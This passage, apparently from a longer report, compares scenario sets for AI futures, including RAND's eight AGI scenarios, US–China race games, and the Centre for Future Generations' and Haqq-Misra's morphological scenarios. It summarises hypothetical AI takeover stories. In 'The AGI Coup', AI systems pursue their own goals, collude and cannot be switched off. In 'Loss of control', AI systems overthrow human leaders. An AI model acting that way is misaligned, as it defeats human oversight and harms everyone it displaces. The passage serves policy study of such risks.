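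The answer on Takahashi's map depends on why no AI system has taken control. The test world is multipolar if the treaty is holding back systems that could otherwise have gained a decisive advantage. It is an ecosystem if no system could have gained one even without the treaty, in which case the treaty matters much less than the blocs may believe.

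## RAND's eight futures for artificial general intelligence

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND present a set of scenarios for American policymakers. They cross the number of actors developing AGI with the effect on the United States and its rivals, and write a short story for each of the eight combinations. They assume throughout that AGI is possible and will transform the world. The scenarios are built around a question governments usually ask, which is whether their own country would gain or lose. This is narrower than Bostrom and Takahashi's question of whether anybody ends up in charge of the world.

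### How the team built the set

The researchers began with academic work on AI and geopolitics. They found little theory there, so they added statements from industry, technologists and independent journalists. They then drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them into the final eight.

Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact and included unlikely ones, because a small chance of a very large loss can deserve as much attention as a likely but modest one. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing $20 billion. But a planner dividing a budget among the eight futures also needs to know roughly how likely each one is, and they give no probabilities.

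The team also drew on assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers set out in a 1993 manual. A planner lists the assumptions on which a plan depends, identifies which might fail, and chooses signposts, observable developments that would give early warning of a failure. For instance, a plan that relies on export controls assumes that rivals cannot make advanced chips themselves. A signpost would be a rival's factory starting to produce such chips in large numbers. The team applies the method by listing, after each scenario, what would have to be true for it to happen. It doesn't publish a separate list of signposts, so readers have to choose their own.

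The interviewees saw five draft scenarios, which are described in an appendix. In two, governance succeeds, either by keeping AGI under control in a "New Renaissance" of discovery or by halting its development. In the other three, governance fails, and the winner is AGI itself, a single country or alliance, or a chaotic mixture of non-state actors. None of the drafts described several states in a lasting balance. The interviewers also asked what other scenarios policymakers should consider, and the final set includes a US–China rivalry.

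RAND dropped the New Renaissance scenario during the revision. The final set classifies outcomes by relative power, so it has no category for a future in which everyone benefits but no one gains power relative to others.

### The grid

The interviewees regularly said that the degree to which AGI development is centralised will be an important influence on what happens next. Only a few actors can take part if development stays expensive or governments restrict the supply of chips. Many more would be able to if a breakthrough made development cheap or if sharing research became common practice.

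| | United States empowered | US adversaries empowered | Both disempowered | Development halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| Centralised: one actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The five futures that don't need a longer description are these:

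- Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads. Firms and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies adopt it faster and deny their rivals the chips to keep up.
- The Corked Bottle. A serious AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts development and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China both sign it, and both secretly continue their work at a slower pace.
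- The New '90s. AI helps attackers more than defenders, so the US government takes direct control of development. Other countries create their AGI more than a year later and are years behind in using it.
- Authoritarian Advantage. AGI makes surveillance nearly perfect and gives dictators the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold. China exports its systems around the world, while unemployment and unrest preoccupy the United States.
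- Mushroom Cloud Computing. China fears that it is falling permanently behind and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. The team compares its position to Japan's before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The scenarios in the last column fit its definition poorly. The team defines a halt as coming before AGI exists and therefore having no effect on geopolitics. But in The Corked Bottle development continues in secret, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing the race to AGI may start a war between nuclear powers.

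### Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier and The AGI Coup

In Cold War 2, the United States and China lead AI development, and each tries to deny the other research and resources. Both attempts fail, and the two countries end up with roughly equivalent AGI. The United States keeps rough economic and military parity but loses its clear edge. Each country tries to lock other countries into its AI systems. Autonomous drones, ships and submarines increase the risk of an accidental war over Taiwan or the South China Sea, and the rivalry leaves little room for cooperation on safety.

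This future requires AGI to be cheap enough for China to match the United States but too expensive for nearly anyone else. Pavel and colleagues state both conditions but don't discuss a third, that neither side's small leads grow into large ones. By the formula in the previous section, if capability doubles every month, a one-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival, and parity could then disappear quickly. Pavel and colleagues call the balance precarious but don't say how it might end. They suggest ways to make it safer, such as greater openness about AGI development and unofficial talks between experts from both countries.

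The Wild Frontier begins when governments lose control of chips and models. Export controls fail, and powerful models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal them, or AGI turns out to be cheap. States, companies, criminals and political radicals all run their own systems, and some less cautious developers train superintelligence. Systems malfunction and may damage critical infrastructure. Governments have to deal with all these problems at once, and they lose power to a much wider set of actors.

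The team mainly assumes that AGI is easy to build and copy, so the leaders cannot stay ahead. It also assumes that safety standards weaken as more developers join in. It compares this world to the 1960s, when many more countries seemed likely to acquire nuclear weapons after China's first test. Only nine countries have them today, which makes the comparison less alarming. But AGI could be harder to contain, because anyone with enough storage can copy a model, while a bomb needs rare material.

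How bad this world would be also depends on the balance between attack and defence. In the Multilateral Coalition story, widespread AGI gives society cheap and effective tools against cyberattacks, and military defence keeps pace with attack. In the Wild Frontier, far more people have AGI, but there is no such protection. The grid therefore leaves out a world in which nearly everyone has AGI and defence keeps pace, which might be the most attractive form of dispersed power.

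In The AGI Coup, a few well-resourced companies race to deploy AGI. They use it to speed up AI research, which soon produces clearly superhuman systems, and armed forces come to rely on it too. The systems coordinate with one another, pursue goals of their own, and become so essential that people who notice the problem can't switch them off. The story depends on four assumptions:

1. Capable AI systems can develop goals that conflict with human interests. The team cites experiments in which AI systems learned unintended goals, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power.
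2. Human oversight and technical safeguards both fail. People tend to defer to automated judgments, especially when they have to decide quickly, and errors may build up if developers use AI systems to supervise more advanced ones.
3. AGI systems can and will collude. Early research suggests that language models might do so, but the team says it assumes collusion on a greater scale than anyone has shown.
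4. A coordinated group of AI systems could overthrow governments. The team finds this hard to assess and doesn't try to explain how it would happen.

The evidence is strongest for the first two assumptions and weakest for the fourth. The third is not strictly necessary because, as Pavel and colleagues point out, people might voluntarily hand over authority for efficiency. They call this possibility highly speculative, but it avoids the hardest step in their scenario, overthrowing governments that resist.

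This future is also difficult to place in one row of the grid because several companies build the AI systems, which then collude and act as one coalition. RAND puts the story in the row where one actor leads, even though it opens with companies and states racing one another. It puts Cold War 2, which has only two leading states, in the row for several actors. The grid would be clearer if it counted developers and independent AI systems separately.

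### Where the grid puts worlds with several powers

Most of the eight futures are multipolar in Bostrom's sense, because nobody clearly takes over the world. The United States leads in Multilateral Coalition, but its rivals survive. Two great powers compete in Cold War 2 and The Corked Bottle, and power is widely scattered in The Wild Frontier. Of these four, only Multilateral Coalition, in which the United States pulls ahead, turns out well. Many interviewees thought that a few AGI systems might be easier to govern and that many systems would pose serious proliferation risks, which may explain some of the pessimism.

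The columns make a balance of power hard to recognise. For example, if the United States holds 30% of world power before AGI, its adversaries 20% and everyone else 50%, the shares afterwards might be 35%, 35% and 30%. The United States would have lost its lead over its adversaries but would hold a larger share of world power than before. This outcome fits both the first and second columns, since each requires only that the named side have more power than it did before AGI.

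Cold War 2 may well be a world of this kind, because both powers use AGI to gain influence over other countries. The team puts it in the second column, presumably because the United States starts ahead, so parity is a loss for it. Policymakers in Washington could reasonably see it that way, but someone in India or Brazil would be more likely to notice that two countries control the technology everyone else depends on.

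Pavel and colleagues recognise the problem and name a fifth end state, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power proportionally relative to the rest of the world. They give it no column because such gains often favour one side, and say they considered it to varying degrees within the first two end states. But losses would often favour one side too, and the case in which both sides lose power does have a column. The difference may reflect the intended readers, since an American policymaker cares more about losing power than about who shares in a gain.

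The team says that the set is not exhaustive and contains only the futures that interviewees paid most attention to. This reasonably explains why some futures are missing, but not why Cold War 2 is under a heading that describes only half of what happens in it. Some interviewees also favoured a "CERN for AI", a single international body that would develop AGI on behalf of many countries, modelled on the European physics laboratory. None of the four outcomes describes this form of centralised development.

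The two axes are also not independent. Cheap training, for example, makes development less centralised and makes it harder for the United States to dominate, while political decisions can affect how centralised development is. The eight futures in the grid are therefore not equally plausible.

This also affects the report's main conclusion, that centralisation is perhaps the most important factor in AGI development. Every outcome in the grid appears in both rows, so knowing the row doesn't rule out any outcome. A planner who knows the row may be able to judge how extreme the outcome will be, since the United States gains much more in The New '90s than in the Multilateral Coalition story. But the team designed the grid to have a story in every cell, so the evidence that centralisation matters comes from the interviews.

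### How centralised development was in 2026

The interviewees were unsure how centralised AGI development would become. Newer figures help answer this for current AI systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that measures AI progress, uses an index that combines many test results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

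The race is close, but 17 changes of leader overstate how often one developer has overtaken another. These figures count models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. Epoch AI lists o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro as successive record-holders among reasoning models from September 2024. Google DeepMind made Gemini and OpenAI made the other four, so only two of the four changes were between companies.

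The leading country has not changed. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. American models still led in scores up to May 2026.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. The test is generous because it counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resampled results. Requiring the open model to score higher outright widens the gap to six months. Even that may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies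 do not always release their best systems.

| Who counts as an actor | The evidence | Nearest row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The lead changes often, though partly within companies | Decentralised |
| Countries | American models have held the lead since 2023 | Centralised |
| Anyone who can run a downloaded model | Four to six months behind the frontier, possibly more | Decentralised, after a delay |

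The same industry therefore belongs in different rows depending on what counts as an actor. This choice matters for policy because export controls on chips affect the gap between countries, while rules about publishing models affect the gap between closed and open models.

The figures don't fit any single future closely. The New '90s requires foreign AGI to arrive more than a year after the American version, but China's average lag was only seven months. Cold War 2 requires equivalent systems, and a seven-month gap may be too large for that. The short delay for open models is some evidence for The Wild Frontier, although the largest models still need expensive hardware to run. None of these systems is AGI as the scenarios describe it, and the gaps could widen if AI begins to speed up its own development.

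Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Such talks make the lack of coordination in Cold War 2 somewhat less likely, but they don't change how many actors develop AI. The Corked Bottle also shows how two governments could sign an agreement and still race.

### A race between two players

Later RAND work focuses more on how the competing powers would behave. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage.

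The payoffs below are invented but have this structure. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

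Root then adds three complications, and each makes competition worse. AGI may produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the two countries may play repeatedly, and one may strike first. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. Suppose each country cooperates until the other commits sabotage, then retaliates forever, and values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's. Permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d). Sabotage brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if d is one half or more.

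The threat of retaliation works only if the game is likely to continue. If there were a 60% chance each year that one side would gain a decisive strategic advantage and end the game, d could be at most 0.4, and cooperation would fail. This may be why repetition doesn't help in a race toward AGI.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version of the game, which includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation. In the invented example, suppose each country that chooses sabotage also adds an expected loss of r to both countries, perhaps because it rushes its own development. If China cooperates, the United States gets 3 from cooperation and 4 − r from sabotage. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 − r from cooperation and 2 − 2r from sabotage. Cooperation is better for the United States in both cases when r is greater than 1.

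Each government's choice depends on how large it believes the risk to be. If the United States puts r at 2 and China puts it at 0.5, the United States cooperates while China commits sabotage, which leaves the United States worse off than if both had cooperated. Beliefs about the size of the prize matter too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, in which participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive US response. Evidence that both governments trust about AI risks might therefore encourage cooperation more than an appeal to their common interests would.

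A game between two governments fits the Cold War 2 scenario, but it leaves out the companies that build most frontier models, the countries that supply chips, and anyone who downloads an open model. Any of them could cause an agreement between Washington and Beijing to fail, and cooperation would probably be harder to maintain in a game with more players.

### An order that keeps competitors stable

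In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from two interdependent conditions that they argue humanity would need to benefit from AI. First, people must be able to live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful control over their own affairs. Second, a global security architecture must keep competing actors stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a summary that describes the paper as being about humanity's capacity to direct its own future, so the argument has reached at least some readers in China.

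The proposal assumes that several competitors will remain, that they can reach a stable relationship without one of them winning, and that people can keep control while using very capable AI. The second is the most doubtful, because in Root's simplest game each country gains from sabotage even if it trusts the other to cooperate. A security architecture would have to change those incentives, and one with strong enough enforcement might amount to a singleton. Still, the paper separates stability among the powers from human control over AI, and it treats a balance among powers as something to design, whereas the 2025 grid mostly treats it as a gain or loss for the United States.

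Other recent work on American strategy also gives less weight to winning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and keeping its long-term options open. They explicitly don't offer a strategy for winning the race or slowing it down. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that AGI's effect on US–China competition has received less rigorous attention than its technical development.

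### The nine trajectories and the test world

| Trajectory | Place in RAND's grid | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau in capability | None | The team assumes transformative AGI, and its halts come from treaties or conflict |
| Slow diffusion under existing institutions | Multilateral Coalition is nearest | Poor; adoption in that story is rapid |
| Negotiated halt | The Corked Bottle | Fair; both main signatories cheat |
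| Fast takeoff, one human-led power dominant | The New '90s or Authoritarian Advantage | Clear; the columns show which side wins |
| Takeover by an AI system | The AGI Coup | Clear |
| Power grab by a few people | Authoritarian Advantage | Poor; it covers rulers who already hold power |
| Lasting competition among AI-equipped powers | Cold War 2, Multilateral Coalition or The Wild Frontier | Split |
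| Gradual loss of human influence | The AGI Coup | Poor; the team mentions it only as a variant |
| War or collapse | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Fair for war; no place for other kinds of collapse |

RAND's grid is the first framework discussed so far to distinguish between American and Chinese dominance. Bostrom would class either as a singleton if it became complete. The grid also gives AI takeover its own cell. It is weakest on ordinary life with useful but limited AI, which the team deliberately excluded by looking for extreme outcomes.

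The test world, with its three blocs, many firms and great numbers of AI agents, belongs in the decentralised row. The treaty limits only some AI systems, so development hasn't halted. The column depends on which bloc the United States belongs to and how powerful the country was before AGI, and the description includes neither fact. If the United States has fallen from a clear lead to parity, the test world is closest to Cold War 2. If its bloc is somewhat stronger than the country was before, the same balance of power counts as a gain for the United States, and the test world belongs beside the Multilateral Coalition.

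If a single world government replaced the three blocs, many firms would still develop AI, so the test world would stay in the same row. But unless one side controlled the new government, the United States and its adversaries would both have lost power, so even a well-run world republic would share a cell with the chaotic world of The Wild Frontier.

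## Scenario sets built by combining factors

RAND's grid combines two factors. Its scenarios can include a treaty, the spread of open models and the quality of safeguards, but the grid doesn't vary these systematically. Morphological analysis can vary many factors at once.

### Counting and cutting

The procedure has five steps, shown here with an invented example.

1. Choose the factors. A team might pick the number of powers that control the world, the speed of takeoff, and whether a treaty between powers limits AI.
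2. Give each factor a few values: one, a few or many powers; a slow or fast takeoff; a treaty or none.
3. Multiply. Three values times two times two gives 12 combinations, each the outline of a possible scenario.
4. Strike out the inconsistent ones. A single power in control of the world has nobody to sign a treaty with, so the team rejects that pair of values. This removes two combinations, one for each speed of takeoff.
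5. Choose a few of the remaining ten that differ widely, and write them up as stories.

Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so nine factors give 512 and 25 give more than 33 million. Analysts therefore usually check whether pairs of values are compatible instead of judging whole combinations. With 25 factors there are only 1,200 pairs to check, and each rejected pair rules out a quarter of all combinations. This method misses cases in which three values conflict even though any two of them are compatible.

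The large number of combinations can make a scenario set look more complete than it is. The combinations are exhaustive only for the chosen factors, and people still decide which pairs are inconsistent and which of the remaining combinations to develop into scenarios.

### Nine yes-or-no questions about AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the method for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers published in July 2025. The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. It cut these to nine by removing those it considered too far back in the chain of causes, such as a global economic crisis, and those it considered mere effects, such as job losses.

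| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even where people can no longer judge its work |
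| Narrow US lead over China | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage |
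| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict advanced AI |

None of the nine parameters covers how many states hold political or military power, or how many AI systems act independently. The parameters on the front-runner, the American lead and open-weight models come closest, but they describe only who has advanced AI. The team considered a parameter for decisive strategic advantage, defined as the ability of AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, but dropped it because such an advantage seemed likely to be an effect of superintelligence. Bostrom's critics dispute this inference from capability to domination.

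The team then struck out combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It gives four rules:

- No automated AI research and no scalable alignment. Without automated research, AI is less likely to become capable enough for alignment to be critical.
- A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without a multilateral agreement. The team thinks the first two cannot both be true while companies lead development.
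- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.
- An escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research. Governments would probably not treat AI as a top security priority without rapid gains.

The first rule can't be meant literally, because it would exclude the team's own Plateau scenario, which has neither automated research nor a solution to alignment. Presumably the team ignored the alignment parameter in such worlds. The second rule removes a contradiction, but it also excludes a large Chinese lead, which RAND had considered worth its own scenario. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead of everyone, there would be a clear front-runner and the top American developer would be less than a year ahead of China, a combination the rule doesn't allow.

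The third rule, which excludes harmless open models, matters most for dispersed power. The team says it left them out because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable set, not because such models are unlikely. Its shorthand for the rule excludes weak guardrails instead, which looks like a slip. RAND's grid, built by a different method, also leaves out harmless open models.

The four rules reduce the original 512 combinations to 210. None of the rules involves useful agents, so that parameter keeps both its values. The rules allow three of the four combinations of open models and guardrails, seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement, and five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 7 by 5 gives 210.

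The team narrowed the remaining combinations to about ten stories through discussion. It grouped similar combinations, picked out world states it considered essential, and asked whether changing a parameter would alter a story's implications for policy. If not, the team didn't write a separate story for that variation. It aimed for about ten because more might overwhelm readers.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to the industry. Most of the formal feedback came in late 2024, and the team kept revising until April 2025. It considered giving probabilities but decided not to, so as to help policymakers take each possibility seriously.

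Expert feedback changed how the scenarios treat multipolar worlds. The draft Arms Race scenario assumed that state-backed competition would lead to open conflict. Experts suggested that nations might show more restraint and settle into a lasting standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The nine parameters alone could hardly have produced the second ending, because none of them covers whether two rivals fight.

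### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the finished set of five scenarios to the public. Much like a two-axis grid, it introduces them through only two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several dominate development. Each scenario splits into two endings.

| Scenario | Ending | What happens | Who holds power at the end |
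|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | A huge training run disappoints in 2027; modest, cheap AI becomes an everyday tool | Existing states and firms, with many users of open models |
| Plateau | Decentralised mayhem | The run succeeds; a similar open model loses its safeguards and cyberattacks spread | Existing states and sellers of cyber defence |
| Big AI | The agent economy | Agents work like digital interns; European open models compete with American ones | Several large firms with real rivals |
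| Big AI | Silicon blackmail | Five American firms dominate, and some withdraw from the EU over regulation | The five firms and the United States |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | A treaty licenses and taxes advanced AI; the world economy grows 7% a year | Treaty states and a few licensed firms |
| Diplomacy | Unstable pause | The United States and China restrict releases but keep developing AI | Two rival governments |
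| Arms race | Hot war | China invades Taiwan, and automated systems escalate the fighting | Undecided |
| Arms race | Multipolar world | A nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce | Three blocs |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | AI runs the economy, and a world government begins to emerge | Mostly AI systems, which consult people |
| Take-off | Loss of control | AI systems overthrow human leaders and build a joint successor | One AI system |

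All the endings except those of Take-off are multipolar by Bostrom's definition, because several states survive and none rules the rest. Only Multipolar world is about the balance of power between them. In that ending, China blockades Taiwan in 2028 and threatens nuclear escalation unless the United States halts its secret AI projects. Both countries agree to pause some military programmes, and the EU and neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories. The EU then argues that it cannot monitor AI it doesn't understand, and obtains advanced AI of its own under joint American and Chinese oversight.

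The story explains more fully than Cold War 2 how a balance might hold. A serious difficulty is that auditors can barely tell ordinary use of an AI system from secret further training. Governments respond by restricting commercial AI, and so give up much of the technology's economic value. The truce survives its first crises, but whether it lasts depends on replacing existing chips with tamper-proof ones that record all training.

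Take-off, by contrast, begins with power divided among several actors. American and Chinese firms both develop superintelligence, and variants of the Chinese system are free to download. Yet both endings move towards a single authority. In Loss of control, AI systems with conflicting goals avoid open war because they fear mutual destruction. They negotiate a weighted compromise and build one successor to pursue it. This is the peaceful merger Bostrom described, except that AI systems merge instead of states. Each system must trust the successor to honour the compromise, and the scenario makes this possible by assuming that the systems solve their own alignment problem in six weeks.

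### The Plateau scenario and the events of 2026

Plateau is the easiest scenario to check, because it includes claims with specific dates and the period they cover has largely passed. In the scenario, coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026, but general agents remain slow and lose track of what they are doing during long tasks. By late 2026, progress has slowed further because high-quality data and investment have both run short. Defence analysts no longer expect AI to provide a decisive military advantage.

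The claim about coding was right, and if anything too cautious. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. That is one AI company's account of its own work, so it isn't typical of all software teams.

The predicted slowdown did not happen. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at least as fast as in the previous year. Agents also became better at long tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. METR's tasks are mostly technical, and AI does well at technical tasks in the Plateau scenario too. Results on ARC-AGI-3, which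 tests AI in unfamiliar interactive environments, are stronger evidence against that scenario. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, when the best score in March had been below 1%.

Funding did not run out either. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest 77% more in 2026 than in the previous year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Plateau's assumption that firms would take years to benefit from AI has held up better. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

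A later plateau is still possible, and the team never claimed that the one in *A bright winter* was likely. But a policymaker can't just move the scenario's dates. The scenario is comfortable largely because agents remain weak and people have time to adapt. If progress stopped in 2028, far more capable systems would already be in use, and the world might look more like *The agent economy* or *Decentralised mayhem*.

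### Power over a thousand years

Haqq-Misra and colleagues used morphological analysis to build their ten futures for the next thousand years. Their set has a factor for political power, unlike the set from the Centre for Future Generations.

The team started with three global factors. The economy has either scarcity or non-scarcity, in which most resources are unlimited. Power belongs to one actor, a few, all or none. Society is either hierarchical or distributed, meaning that people mostly deal with one another as equals. These give 16 combinations and 20 pairs of values from different factors. The team scored each pair's consistency from 0 (none) to 3 (high) and rejected the 8 pairs that scored below 2, which left only three combinations.

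| Who rules | Economy | Society | Guiding myth | Dator's archetype | Final scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | Scarcity | Hierarchical | Philosopher-king | Discipline and collapse | 1 |
| A few actors | Scarcity | Hierarchical | Survival of the fittest | Growth and collapse | 4 |
| All | Non-scarcity | Distributed | Pure democracy | Transformation | 5 |

With one ruler, power becomes more concentrated over time and most people's lives get worse. The world ruled by a few is the closest to the present one, and unrestrained competition shapes its politics. Under distributed power, breakthroughs have ended scarcity, and people share both decisions and resources. Rule by none appears in no scenario, because every combination that included it contained a rejected pair.

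A second table covers technology. Its five factors are how far technology overlaps with the living world, where in the solar system it is concentrated, whether anyone designs it as a whole, how autonomous it is, and the size of its smallest connected parts. They produce 360 combinations, of which 11 survived a stricter test that accepted only pairs with the top score. A combination of five values contains ten pairs, and all ten have to pass. The researchers grouped the 11 into six clusters. (One of the values for location is "multipolar", but it refers to technology centred on more than two places in space, so a single dictator could rule a multipolar world in this sense.)

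Together the two tables allow 16 times 360, or 5,760, combinations. The combinations that survived from each table gave 3 times 11, or 33, pairings. The researchers kept the 16 pairings whose underlying myths they considered compatible, then merged clusters of these into ten scenarios. Compatibility between myths is a looser standard than consistency between facts. The researchers judged a philosopher-king, for example, compatible only with technology like today's.

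Big Brother Is Watching is the only scenario with a single ruler, an autocrat who rations resources on a closely monitored Earth. Scenarios with rule by a few include Wild West, in which rivals compete for dwindling resources, and Ouroboros, in which oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe and civilisation repeatedly grows and collapses. Scenarios with distributed power include Golden Age, in which people have abundance and keep technology subordinate to human needs, and Deus Ex Machina, in which sentient AI leaves Earth and gives the remaining humans machines that provide for them.

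Of the ten scenarios, only Deus Ex Machina has what the researchers call rapid growth. Its energy use rises by 0.98% a year, or about 17,000-fold over the millennium. In Hanson's emulation economy, by contrast, output doubles roughly every month. Growth that fast could not continue for a thousand years, so a framework for the very long run can describe little of a takeoff except what might remain afterwards.

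### Why distributed power comes with the end of scarcity

In this set, power is never widely shared unless scarcity has ended, and scarcity never ends under one ruler or a few. Both results come from the scores given to pairs of values. For example, the set excludes a world with scarcity, rule by all and a distributed society. Rule by all and a distributed society appear together in a surviving combination, so that pair must have passed. The researchers must therefore have rejected scarcity with rule by all, scarcity with a distributed society, or both. Changing one or two of the 20 scores would add this world to the set.

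The scores determine the pairing, but the scores themselves are the researchers' judgement. There is a reasonable argument for that judgement. When there isn't enough for everyone, somebody has to decide who goes without, and whoever controls the supply can demand obedience in return, a source of power that abundance takes away.

But people can also share scarce goods by voting or trading, without a ruler to hand them out. The Global Scenario Group paired dispersed power with a simple economy in its eco-communalism scenario, where small communities combine low growth with face-to-face democracy. Another group of researchers thought dispersed power required the end of scarcity, which suggests that neither pairing is logically necessary.

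Abundance under a single ruler is also possible. If machines produced everything people needed, the machines' owner could still refuse to supply anyone who disobeyed. A friendly machine singleton, one of Bostrom's examples, might provide plenty for everyone while keeping the final say on everything. Neither world fits any scenario in the set, although both are common concerns in writing about AI.

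The researchers also use "non-scarcity" fairly loosely. They classify Restoration as non-scarcity with distributed power, although in it civilisation has collapsed and lost its advanced technology, and regional networks share knowledge of simple, locally made tools. They classify Living with the Land, in which people live by crafts and subsistence farming, as scarcity with rule by a few. If non-scarcity can mean having enough of the basics, distributed power requires much less than the word "breakthrough" suggests.

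The researchers used Anthropic's language model Claude to make a first assessment of each pair, with short arguments for and against consistency, which they then reviewed and corrected. They say Claude saved a lot of time but made some errors. Claude also wrote the first descriptions of the combinations, including drafts of 300 to 500 words for the final ten, while the researchers chose the archetypes and myths themselves. A language model learns from existing writing, so it may repeat familiar associations, such as one between abundance and democracy. People do this too, and reviewers who read a persuasive argument before scoring a pair may be less likely to notice such an association. Scoring some pairs before reading Claude's arguments would have shown the researchers how much those arguments influenced them.

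### Crossing AI with society

Virmajoki and Laakkonen give a reason to be careful about discarding such combinations. They ask what would have happened if countries had been able to build atomic bombs in the early 1930s. In reality, the United States got the bomb first, at the end of a world war, and the Soviet Union followed. During the Depression, several governments might have acquired it, including those of Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. The physics would have been the same, but the number of nuclear powers and their intentions would have been different, which could have led to early nuclear wars or to mutual fear that prevented the Second World War.

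Their remedy is to combine scenarios of AI with scenarios of society by "injecting" each AI scenario into each scenario of its surroundings, which can be as large as the world or as small as a single organisation. One of their examples is software that finds links between distant fields of research. It could lead to new collaborations in a university that rewards them but would achieve little in one whose departments resist change. They also suggest repeating the exercise for three periods: up to 5 years ahead, from 5 to 15 years, and beyond 15.

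Combining each of the five main scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations with each of the three political arrangements in the technosphere study would give 15 worlds, or 45 over three periods. Some of these appear in neither set, such as an AI plateau under a single ruler, who might use modest but reliable AI for surveillance. Others would be hard to interpret, such as Arms race under a single ruler, since that scenario assumes at least two governments. Planners would still have to choose among the worlds, but they would see which ones they were leaving out.

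Adding AI to a social scenario once may not be enough, however. The atomic bomb entered a world at war and then helped create the Cold War, and AI may likewise transform the society that planners chose in advance. Planners would then need to revise the social scenario after adding AI and ask how the changed society would develop AI further. This matters more for a takeoff than for a plateau, because a takeoff would change society more.

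### The nine trajectories and the test world

| Trajectory | Centre for Future Generations | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau in capability | A bright winter; clear | Wild West or Golden Age; fair |
| Slow diffusion under existing institutions | A bright winter or The agent economy; clear | Wild West; fair, but nothing marks the pace |
| Negotiated halt | Unstable pause or Multipolar world; fair, since both halts are partial | No good place |
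| Fast takeoff, one human-led power dominant | No good place | Big Brother Is Watching; poor, since its technology resembles today's |
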